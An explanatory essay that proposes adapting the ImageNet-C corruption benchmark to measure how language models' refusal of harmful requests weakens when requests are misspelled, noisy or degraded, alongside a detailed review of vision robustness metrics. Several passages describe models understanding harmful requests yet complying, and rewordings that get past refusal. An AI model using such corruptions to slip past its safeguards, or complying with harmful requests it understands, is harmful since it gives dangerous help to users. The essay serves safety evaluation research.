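# Using Common-Corruption Benchmarks to Measure How Refusal Degrades

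## Refusal, comprehension and ordinary damage to inputs

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests because they judge that a helpful answer would enable harm. Requests often contain typing errors. Someone in a hurry might type "how do i get red wien out of a wol carpt", and readers can still tell that the question is about a wine stain. If a request for help with something the developer's rules forbid contained the same kind and number of errors, the model should refuse it just as it would refuse the correctly typed version, because the errors don't change what the user wants.

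Whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the text is damaged is a question of robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working when its input is worse than its makers planned for. Computer vision has an established method for measuring this. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged photographs in 15 standard ways, at five strengths each, and measured how often image classifiers misclassified them. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, suggests a way to study refusal. Researchers could damage harmful requests step by step and look for the point at which a model still understands them but no longer refuses.

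### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns language in pretraining, by predicting text from a very large body of writing. It learns to refuse mostly in post-training, a later stage in which developers shape the model into an assistant. Developers describe the behavior they want in written rules. Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's models should follow instructions except in categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a short list of hard constraints, one of which forbids significant help with a bioweapons attack.

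*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to follow such rules. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model work through the policy before it answers. They discard the unsafe answers and train on the rest without the policy attached, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

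Older OpenAI models learned to carry out or refuse requests according to the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, the company moved to a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A fully unsafe answer gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness, perhaps a polite refusal with good pointers elsewhere, gets 0.6, while a reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets only 0.45. Clearly harmful requests still get a refusal, but it may run to several paragraphs and contain real advice, so counting apologies is a poor way to count refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research towards replies of this type.

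The training works well on undamaged requests, though not perfectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for single harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of replies did not facilitate the harm, compared with 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which uses such instructions. The model refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in these two settings, respectively, so it did not get its safety scores by refusing everything. Any fall in refusal on damaged requests has to be measured against a baseline like this, because even undamaged requests do not always get safe replies.

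### Why refusal can fail while comprehension survives

To refuse a request properly, a model has to recover the request's meaning and then recognise that meaning as disallowed. It can't do the second step if the first fails. If only the second fails, the model can interpret the request but has no basis for refusing it.

The second step is sensitive to wording even when the text is undamaged. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained on the older boundary, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. The model had no trouble understanding either request, but they differed in their signs of bad intent.

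Research on models' internal workings has also found that a model can recognise an instruction as harmful and still carry it out. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, at two places in the prompt. At the last token (word fragment) of the user's instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, after some formatting tokens, the hidden states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the harmful instructions it was about to carry out were grouped with the other accepted ones.

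The same researchers then asked the model whether each of a set of harmless instructions could cause harm, while pushing its hidden states along one of two directions. Pushing along the "harmfulness" direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the "refusal" direction, which on its own makes a model decline, generally left the answer at no. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and saw the same structure in five model families. A model can thus recognize a request as harmful and still comply. Much of this evidence comes from prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards, so it leaves open whether a typing error or a noisy microphone would have the same effect.

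Ordinary damage to inputs might weaken refusal more than comprehension. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes an explanation from Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization", in which models learn language from far more data than they learn safety from, so their understanding generalizes more widely than their refusals. Pretraining text contains plenty of bad spelling. If safety training contains much less of it, refusal should fail before comprehension as the spelling gets worse. Safety training also seems able to fail without an adversary. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) points to generic disturbances that can weaken a model's safety behaviour, such as rounding its stored numbers to save memory, although these alter the model rather than its input.

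Some evidence points the other way. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave speech models explicitly harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. The models refused about as often in speech as in text, so refusal can carry over to a very different form of input. But the study did not test increasing levels of noise, and a model that still refuses in moderate noise may refuse less often in louder noise.

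### Four things that can happen

Take a harmful request, damage it, and send it to a model. Leaving aside mixed replies, there are four outcomes.

- The model understands the request and refuses it. Safety training has survived the damage.
- The model understands the request and carries it out, in part or in full.
- The model does not understand the request and deflects: it answers some other question, asks what the user meant, or produces nonsense.
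- The model does not understand the request and declines it, typically by replying that it cannot read the message. The name for this is abstention.

Only the second outcome is the failure of interest. The last two involve no harmful help, but they are not evidence that safety training worked, because a model without it would respond the same way to text it could not read. A benchmark that counts them as refusals will make a confused model look careful, while one that counts deflection as non-refusal will report a safety failure when the model only failed to read the request.

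Existing benchmarks often don't record this difference. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, which also come in 20 altered forms, including a misspelled one. It classes a reply as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, and as refusal otherwise, even if the reply never explicitly refuses. This rule is sensible for measuring whether a model gave harmful help, but it cannot separate the first outcome from the third and fourth.

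Wang and colleagues come closer in another part of *VoxSafeBench*, where the words are harmless and the risk lies in the sound, as when a child asks how to change a ceiling light. Their judge has a separate label, SKIP, for broken, off-topic or generic replies. They also ask the model directly about the sound, such as whether the speaker is a child or an adult, to check whether it missed the cue or noticed it and did not act on it. The leading models usually noticed the cue but answered as usual. A test of damaged requests needs a similar second question, about what the model understood from the input, before anyone can assign a reply to one of the four outcomes.

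### Corruption and attack

Most research on how safeguards fail concerns attacks rather than ordinary damage to inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to each separately. They measure corruption robustness as an expected value, the probability that a classifier still labels a random image correctly after a randomly chosen type of damage, with each type weighted by approximately how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness, in the usual formulation they quote, is a minimum. It is the classifier's accuracy under whichever change to the image, within a small size limit, lowers that accuracy most.

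Corruption robustness measures average performance, while adversarial robustness measures the worst case. The changes to the input also differ in origin, since someone fits an adversarial perturbation to a particular model, while fog is the same whichever classifier receives the image.

In text, the same misspelled sentence can be corruption or an attack, depending on how it was produced. A user's accidental typo that happens to make the model comply is corruption, but the same typo is an attack if someone tried 200 misspellings on that model and kept the one that worked. Average and worst-case measures of refusal can differ widely. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of two GPT-4-series models, the overall refusal rate was above 94%, yet for about a third of the prompts that drew a refusal, at least one small rewording with the same meaning did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6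 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a worst-case measure, in which the model passes a series of attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Worst-case results don't show how well a current model handles daily use. A model that fails on one rewording in a thousand and a model that fails on half of them both fail in the worst case, though their users would notice the difference. A model that withstands every possible change to its input will also withstand typing errors, but nobody can certify a current model to that standard.

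Damaged inputs are common in daily use. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApch chatbot with 96 users, found spelling errors in 9% of the free-form queries. This was a small group on one service, and the share will differ elsewhere, but it is not negligible. Yet most evaluations of language models assume clean text, as *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) notes. By contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech recognition researchers pay more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to adversarial audio, because the ordinary noises are always present and remain unsolved.

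Noise can cause harm at different stages, depending on the system. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that take in sound directly from pipelines that first transcribe it and then pass the text to a language model. In a pipeline, transcription errors carry over into that text, so the language model may never receive the speaker's words. Poor focus, low light and heavy file compression degrade everyday images such as phone photographs and document scans, and all three are among the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

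Accidental failures of refusal matter even though people with harmful aims can attack the model deliberately. Such failures may add little to the danger from people who are determined and skilled, but they also affect everyone else, including users who aren't trying to defeat a safeguard. A person in distress who asks about methods of self-harm may well type badly, and refusal matters at least as much then as when the spelling is good.

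### The selective failure range

The comprehension rate *C*(*s*) is the share of inputs at severity level *s* whose meaning the model recovers, as measured by a separate task such as transcription. The refusal rate *R*(*s*) is the share of harmful requests the model refuses at the same level. Given a comprehension threshold *c* and a refusal threshold *r*, the selective failure range is the set of severity levels at which *C*(*s*) is still above *c* but *R*(*s*) has dropped below *r*.

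The figures in this table are invented, to show how the definition works with both thresholds at 80%.

| Severity level | Comprehension rate | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Deflection or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99% | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 4 | 55% | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| 5 | 15% | 9% | 4% | 87% |

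This analysis uses only level 3. Refusal is far lower at level 5, but mostly because the model can no longer make out the requests, so judging by refusal rates alone would make the most garbled inputs seem the most dangerous. At level 3, the model understood 92% of requests and refused 70%. If both rates come from the same requests, it must have understood at least 22% of them without refusing.

Level 4 lies outside the range because comprehension has fallen to 55%, but a comprehension threshold of 50% would have included it. The same subtraction gives a floor of 20% at level 4, which is more than a third of the requests that the model understood, compared with about a quarter at level 3. If a benchmark published only the range, without the two curves it is based on, readers could not see how much the result depends on the choice of thresholds.

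The selective failure range can also be empty. Comprehension and refusal might decline together, refusal might hold steady until the text is unreadable, or damage might make a model more likely to treat requests as suspicious, which would increase refusal. Can researchers use a benchmark modeled on ImageNet-C to determine which of these happens in a real language model and, if there is a selective failure range, where it begins and ends?

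## ImageNet-C: how a corruption benchmark is built and scored

A refusal benchmark modelled on ImageNet-C would borrow its use of a fixed set of corrupted inputs and its method for combining thousands of results into one score. Vision researchers have used both since 2019 and have found several ways the results can mislead.

### Seventy-five test conditions

Hendrycks and Dietterich started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier chooses one of 1,000 categories for each image, and its error rate is the share of images for which its first choice is wrong. A separate program produces each of their 15 kinds of damage, which fall into four families.

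| Family | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, strong daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlarging a small image, saving to a smaller file |

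Each program has five severity levels, which makes 75 test conditions and 3.75 million damaged images. The mildest damage is barely noticeable, and the worst can leave little to recognise. All 75 conditions use the same photographs, so any difference in a classifier's error rate between conditions comes from the damage rather than from harder pictures. The damage varies somewhat at random within a level, with a different fog cloud for each image, for example. The researchers saved everything as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noisy images also have slight compression damage.

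Researchers should not train classifiers on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so clearly if they did. They can still crop and mirror the training images, or use distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. The rule exists because earlier researchers had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types. A classifier trained on the test corruptions would therefore get a score that overstated how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions. Developers can tune on four extra corruptions, one for each family, that don't count towards the score.

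### Corruption error and mCE

Take one corruption. Let E₁ to E₅ be the classifier's error rates at the five severity levels, and A₁ to A₅ those of a reference model. The corruption error, as a percentage, is

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. A lower score is better. The reference model, a 2012 classifier called AlexNet, scores 100 by definition.

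Dividing a classifier's errors by a reference model's makes scores comparable across corruptions of unequal difficulty. Averaged over the five severity levels, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. After the division, a classifier with half AlexNet's error rate scores 50% on either corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any model can serve as the reference, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the classifier's own average error.

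The benchmark needs a wide range of corruptions as well as a common scale. In one experiment, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on the images before passing them to ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Its mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest this was probably because the program also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, which raised the error more than removing noise lowered it. If the benchmark had contained only noise, the same program could have improved the score.

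The formula adds up the five error rates, so their order doesn't affect the result. A classifier whose error rises steadily can get the same mCE as one whose error stays low up to level 3 and then jumps. The mCE can rank models, but it doesn't show the level at which a model starts to fail, so finding a selective failure range requires the five separate rates.

### Relative mCE

A classifier that makes fewer errors on everything will have a low mCE, even if damage to the images costs it as much accuracy as it costs other classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second score based on the rise in error. With E₀ and A₀ as the two models' error rates on clean images,

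Relative CE = 100 × [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 corruptions.

The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example with a single corruption.

| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 40% | 20% |
| Average error over five severities | 80% | 64% |
| Rise in error | 40 points | 44 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 33% | 45% |

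The new model's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%, so it makes a fifth fewer errors than the reference on corrupted images. Its relative corruption error is 44/40, or 110%. The new model is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, but it loses more accuracy than the reference when images are corrupted.

The clean error has to be subtracted at each of the five severities. In the example, this gives (320 − 100)/(400 − 200), or 110%. Subtracting it only once would give (320 − 20)/(400 − 40), or 83%, and the new model would seem to degrade less than the reference. The original paper prints the formula without brackets, which leaves room for this mistake. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds the brackets, and the published results fit that version. On JPEG compression, AlexNet's error averages 60.7%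 and ResNet-50's corruption error is 77%, so ResNet-50's error must average 77% of AlexNet's, or about 46.7%. Subtracting the clean errors of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50 leaves rises of 17.2 and 22.8 points, and a relative corruption error of about 133%. The published figure is 132%, and the gap is due to rounding. Subtracting once would give about 81%.

These are some of the 2019 results.

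| Classifier | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error fell by almost half and the mCE fell by nearly a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed, and that the better mCE came mostly from better overall accuracy. The ResNeXt models, which combine features from more parallel paths, improved on both mCE and relative mCE.

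That conclusion depends on counting lost accuracy in percentage points. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error is about 79%, and ResNet-50's is about 61% according to the published scores. These are rises of 35 and 37 points, so ResNet-50 looks slightly worse. But AlexNet had only 56.5 points of accuracy to lose, while ResNet-50 had 76.1. AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about half, so by that measure robustness had improved a good deal. Both ways of counting are valid, and readers can use either if a benchmark publishes its raw error rates.

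The relative score is also unstable where the reference model hardly degrades, because it divides by that model's increase in error. SqueezeNet, a small network with about the same clean error as AlexNet, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, partly because it handles compression badly and partly because AlexNet's error rises by only 17 points there. A refusal version of the score would be unstable in the same way if the reference model almost never stopped refusing.

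### ImageNet-P and flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion test, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a classifier's predictions keep changing as an image changes slightly, which error rates don't show. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames, with a very small change at each step. There are ten types of sequence. In one, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it tilts, brightens or grows.

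The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames on which the classifier's answer changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, it is the number of changes divided by *m*(*n* − 1). A classifier that changes its answer three times over a sequence of 31 frames, which has 30 neighbouring pairs, has a flip probability of 10% on that sequence. In noise sequences, each noisy frame is made from the original rather than from the previous frame, so it is compared with the clean first frame. Dividing the flip probability for each perturbation type by AlexNet's gives a flip rate, and the average over the ten types is the mean flip rate.

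ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of neighbouring frames as an image gradually changed scale, even though each step altered the image only slightly. Stability across frames is partly separate from accuracy on corrupted images. VGG-19 has a worse mean corruption error (mCE) than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

Because flip probability doesn't use correct labels, it is easy to measure, but a classifier that gives every frame the same wrong label gets a perfect score. A chatbot that refused every request would too.

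### What a severity level measures

The five levels of each corruption are settings in a program, such as the width of a blur or the amount of noise. Level 3 of one corruption may not be as bad as level 3 of another, and the five steps may not be evenly spaced.

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each severity level changes an image, applying ImageNet-C's corruptions to photographs from the COCO dataset. One of their three measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. At level 3, Gaussian noise scores 0.513 and pixelation 0.227. Impulse noise scores higher at level 1 (0.309) than JPEG compression does at level 3 (0.286). Scores for the elastic transformation don't rise steadily with severity level. From level 1 to level 5 they are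 0.424, 0.511, 0.207, 0.332 and 0.404, which makes level 3 the mildest.

These measures compare a corrupted image with the original, but they don't measure how hard the image is to recognise. An elastic transformation moves parts of the picture around, which the comparison may penalise heavily even when a viewer could easily recognise the image. Becker and colleagues treat the numbers only as descriptions of strength.

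Human viewers provide a more direct yardstick. For *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 people online. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers used an established formula for perceived image quality to place every damaged image on a scale from 0 (no visual information lost) to 1 (all of it lost). They divided this scale into 40 bins and found that ImageNet-C's images fill between 33% of them, for motion blur and frosted glass blur, and 59%, for brightness. With Gaussian noise, almost no images fell in the milder half of the scale.

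Gaps in the range of damage tested can change which model looks better. Two versions of ResNet-50 trained on artistically restyled photographs swapped ranks on Gaussian noise when the test covered more of that range. Shen and colleagues propose sampling the damage continuously and plotting accuracy against visual change for people and for each model. Their human-relative score is 1 minus the fraction of the area under the human curve that lies above the model's curve, so a model that is never worse than people scores 1. On Gaussian noise, none of their 21 models reached 1 for accuracy, although the best three beat people once the damage had removed more than 85% of the visual information. The quality formula used to measure visual change works only for damage to pixels, not for geometric changes such as rotation.

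Poor calibration of the severity levels affects ImageNet-C's ranking of models by mCE less than one might expect. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for some corruptions being harsher than others, and the sum ignores the order of the levels. A gap in coverage is more serious, because no later calculation can recover errors at strengths that nobody tested. But poor calibration is a basic problem for anyone who wants to say at what level a model begins to fail, since "level 3" has no meaning outside its own corruption. Defining a selective failure range by the comprehension rate at each level, rather than by the level's number, avoids part of this problem.

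### When the damage is no longer new

In 2019, a classifier trained only on ImageNet had not seen most of the corruptions before the test. Newer models train on hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found matching pictures. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION. A high score may therefore reflect training on the test corruptions, which the original rule was meant to discourage.

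Their replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six distortions too odd to be common online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it in short bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the image sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with patches of other pictures, or lay alternating light and dark squares across it. LAION-C's distance from LAION is about 70. The researchers tuned the five levels so that the easiest is nearly trivial and the hardest reduces either people or a standard vision model to guessing.

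For a comparison between models and people, 19 students completed a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a student looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick one of 16 categories.

| | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| Best vision model (EVA-G) | 67.5% |
| Best human scores | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human | 47.0% |
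| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The best model's lead comes mainly from the distortions that cover or relight the image. For example, it scored 97.2% on the light and dark squares, where the best human result was 63.4%. The best people beat every model on the mosaics, however. Covering the object may also make the comparison less fair than it looks. The patches hide about 92% of the object at the highest level, and Li and colleagues suspect that models sometimes infer the category from the remaining background.

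This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that people still do better than models across the full range of ordinary corruptions. Viewing time can't explain the difference, because the people who did better had far less time to look at the images. The more likely reason is that the two studies used different models and very different kinds of corruptions, so "better than humans" holds only for a given set of corruptions.

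Models' familiarity with the corruptions is a fair objection to ImageNet-C if the benchmark is supposed to measure how they handle damage they have never seen. It matters less if the aim is to predict how they will handle ordinary photographs, since a model that learned about blur from the web can read blurry pictures. LAION-C tests models on unfamiliar damage, but its distortions are ones that no camera produces. The strongest recent models do well on those distortions too, which suggests that their progress on ImageNet-C doesn't come only from familiarity with its corruptions.

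A related complaint is that gains on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. Across 40 models that all did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 with LAION-C, which by their measure means the two benchmarks order about one in six pairs of models differently. In an extreme case, they trained a large model on LAION-C's own distortions, and its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They did this to prove that the images were still solvable, but it also shows that a score means little once a model has been trained on the benchmark's distortions.

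Vision researchers have responded mostly by building more test sets. The survey by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues lists one with ten corruptions chosen to be as visually different from ImageNet-C's as possible, one that uses scene depth to make fog and blur more realistic, and one that applies corruptions in pairs. A model that improves on all of these sets probably hasn't just fitted one list of corruptions, though all the corruptions are synthetic.

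### Questions about damaged images

Multimodal language models answer text questions about images, so their behaviour on damaged images is closer to that of a chatbot deciding whether to refuse. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which has 40 corruption types and sorts its questions by 34 capabilities, so the results can show which abilities each corruption affects. For example, when blur went from its mildest to its most severe level, DeepSeek-VL's accuracy fell by 25% at recognising objects and their parts and by 17% at spatial perception.

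MLLM-IC also uses human judgement to set some severity levels. Where a setting has a natural maximum, Qiu and colleagues divide its range into five levels. Where it doesn't, the top level is the strongest damage at which people can still recognise the image, and the other four divide up the range below that. They also checked whether artificial motion blur resembles real motion blur. On the same kind of distance measure that Li and colleagues used, artificially blurred photographs were 15.9 away from photographs with real blur, while sharp photographs were 22.9 away from them. That is encouraging for motion blur, but they did not repeat the check for the other 39 types of damage.

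On a smaller version of the benchmark, the average accuracy of 11 models fell from 65.0% on clean images to 60.1% on corrupted ones. The accuracy of one weak model, MiniGPT-4, rose from 27.7% to 28.3%.

Some questions can be answered without looking at the image, so damaging the image will not affect them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) controls for this by also asking every question with the image removed. It measures how much images help a model by subtracting its accuracy without images from its accuracy with clean ones, then expresses the loss from each corruption as a share of that difference. Images added 46.7 points on average on MMBench, where most questions require looking, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which relies more on reasoning. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored about half a point higher on MMMU-Pro with damaged images than with clean ones. That is two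 to three questions out of 532, so the gain probably reflects how little the model used the images more than any benefit from damage.

Saxena and colleagues also found that the apparent strength of a corruption poorly predicted its effect. Averaged over nine models, mild frosted glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a severe cut in brightness lowered them by 1.6. The glass blur did more harm at its low setting than at its high one. They suspect that the models, which process an image in small square patches, depend on the fine spatial arrangement within each patch. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that different corruptions disturb perception in fundamentally different ways.

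They also calculated an mCE, using the least accurate model on each question set as the reference. That was Gemma-3-12B for MMBench and Molmo2-8B for MMMU-Pro, so a score of 85 on one set is not comparable with an 85 on the other. Rankings also differed between the sets, with InternVL3.5-14B first of nine on MMMU-Pro and seventh on MMBench.

Damage can also turn wrong answers into right ones. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes perform better on lower-quality images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines where such gains come from by comparing each model's answer on a clean image with its answer on the damaged version, using 13 models, 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 corruptions and five severity levels.

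| Answer on clean image | Answer on damaged image | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

About a tenth of the answers that were wrong on the clean image became right on the damaged one. Sui and colleagues also scored how well each model's confidence matched its correctness. As severity rose, this score got worse for questions the model had originally answered correctly and better for those it had got wrong. They attribute the improvement to instability rather than better perception. This is plausible, because a model that lost the image entirely and guessed again at random on four-option questions would correct a quarter of its mistakes.

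In a test of 849 questions, overall accuracy fell by about seven points after damage, but about one answer in six switched between right and wrong. The questions were chosen from a pool of 4,000 partly because damage tended to change their answers, so switches should be rarer on ordinary questions. Counting switches in both directions would also suit refusal, since damage could make a model refuse some requests it used to answer and answer others it used to refuse.

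## From classification error to refusal: what has to change

ImageNet-C needs only one measurement per test condition because corrupting a photograph doesn't change its correct label. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog in the heaviest fog, so any other answer is an error. The right response to a harmful request, however, depends on whether the model can still read it. If it can, it should refuse. Once the damage has destroyed the meaning, there is nothing left to refuse, and "I can't read this" is a good reply. Researchers who adapt the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich can keep its fixed items, graded levels and clean baseline, but they have to replace its single error rate with two curves, the comprehension rate *C*(*s*) and the refusal rate *R*(*s*).

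### Two curves over severity

The model results below are invented. In this example, a level belongs to the selective failure range when *C*(*s*) is at least 0.85 and *R*(*s*) is at most 0.80.

| Severity level | *C*(*s*) | *R*(*s*) | Share understood but not refused | In the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 | No |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 to 0.05 | No |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.20 | Yes |
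| 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.38 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 to 0.30 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.10 | No |

The range consists of levels 2 and 3. Refusal is also low at level 4, but comprehension has dropped too far to include that level. At level 5, refusal rises back to 0.90, although the model understands only a quarter of the requests. It presumably refuses most of the others because it can't read them.

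An mCE-style average would hide this dip and recovery by reducing *R*(*s*) over levels 1 to 5 to a single number, 0.794. Dividing by a reference model's rates would not restore the shape, and it causes further problems on real refusal data.

Level 2 is in the range only because the rule includes 0.80 itself. With 100 requests per level, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 0.80 is about 8 points, so the test couldn't establish whether the model's true rate is above or below the threshold. With 1,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points.

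The fourth column is a range because the two rates don't determine how many requests the model understood but didn't refuse. At level 4, the model failed to refuse 30% of the requests and failed to understand 40%. It might have understood none of the requests it didn't refuse, in which case it did nothing dangerous, or it might have understood all of them. Two models with identical curves could differ that much. To tell them apart, researchers have to record whether each model understood each request and whether it refused, then match the two records by request.

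### What a refusal leaves open

When a classifier answers "dog", its answer shows what it recognised. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" shows much less, because a model can give it whether it understood the request, recognised only one alarming word or couldn't read anything at all. A benchmark therefore gets evidence of comprehension only when safety training fails and the model complies, since a model can hardly give a detailed, relevant answer to a harmful request it didn't understand.

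Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured how often models' refusals fail to match their understanding of a request. They tested AI assistants of the kind built into smart glasses, which see through the user's camera, on 2,902 harmful requests. They recorded refusals and separately asked nine models what the user wanted to do and what harm would follow. A request counted as understood only if the model identified both. These are the results for four of the models when they heard the request and replied in text.

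| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, refused | Not understood, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 33.0% | 9.5% | 43.6% |

VITA-1.5 has a slightly higher refusal rate than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (26.0% against 23.4%), but this doesn't show that it is safer, because it understood only about one in six of the requests it refused, compared with about three in five for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

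Across all nine models, Han and colleagues found a refusal rate of 50.2% for understood requests and 24.4% for the rest. With a gap like that, *R*(*s*) can fall simply because the model understands fewer requests. If both rates stayed fixed while damage cut comprehension from 90% to 50%, overall refusal would drop from about 48% to 37%.

### Ways to measure comprehension

Each of the tasks that could supply *C*(*s*) measures something slightly different from comprehension.

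The simplest method is transcription, in which the model writes out the damaged request and a program compares the result with the original. This is easy to run and objective, but it counts wrong words rather than lost meaning. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) added noise to recordings of radio calls near airports without control towers, transcribed them automatically and had three language models classify the hazard from the transcript. The classifications stayed fairly stable as the noise increased, so the imperfect transcripts still carried much of what the models needed. Conversely, losing the single word "not" barely changes the error count but reverses the meaning.

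The model under test should do the transcribing itself. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) degraded clean documents to resemble poor scans and asked questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from 82.5% to 24.4% when a conventional text-recognition program read the pages, but a vision-language model reading them still scored 75.6%. Using the conventional program to decide which requests were readable would therefore have set the limit at much too low a level of damage for the vision-language model. On real poor scans, however, that model answered only 17.6% of questions correctly, so simulated damage can also make a model's reading look better than it is.

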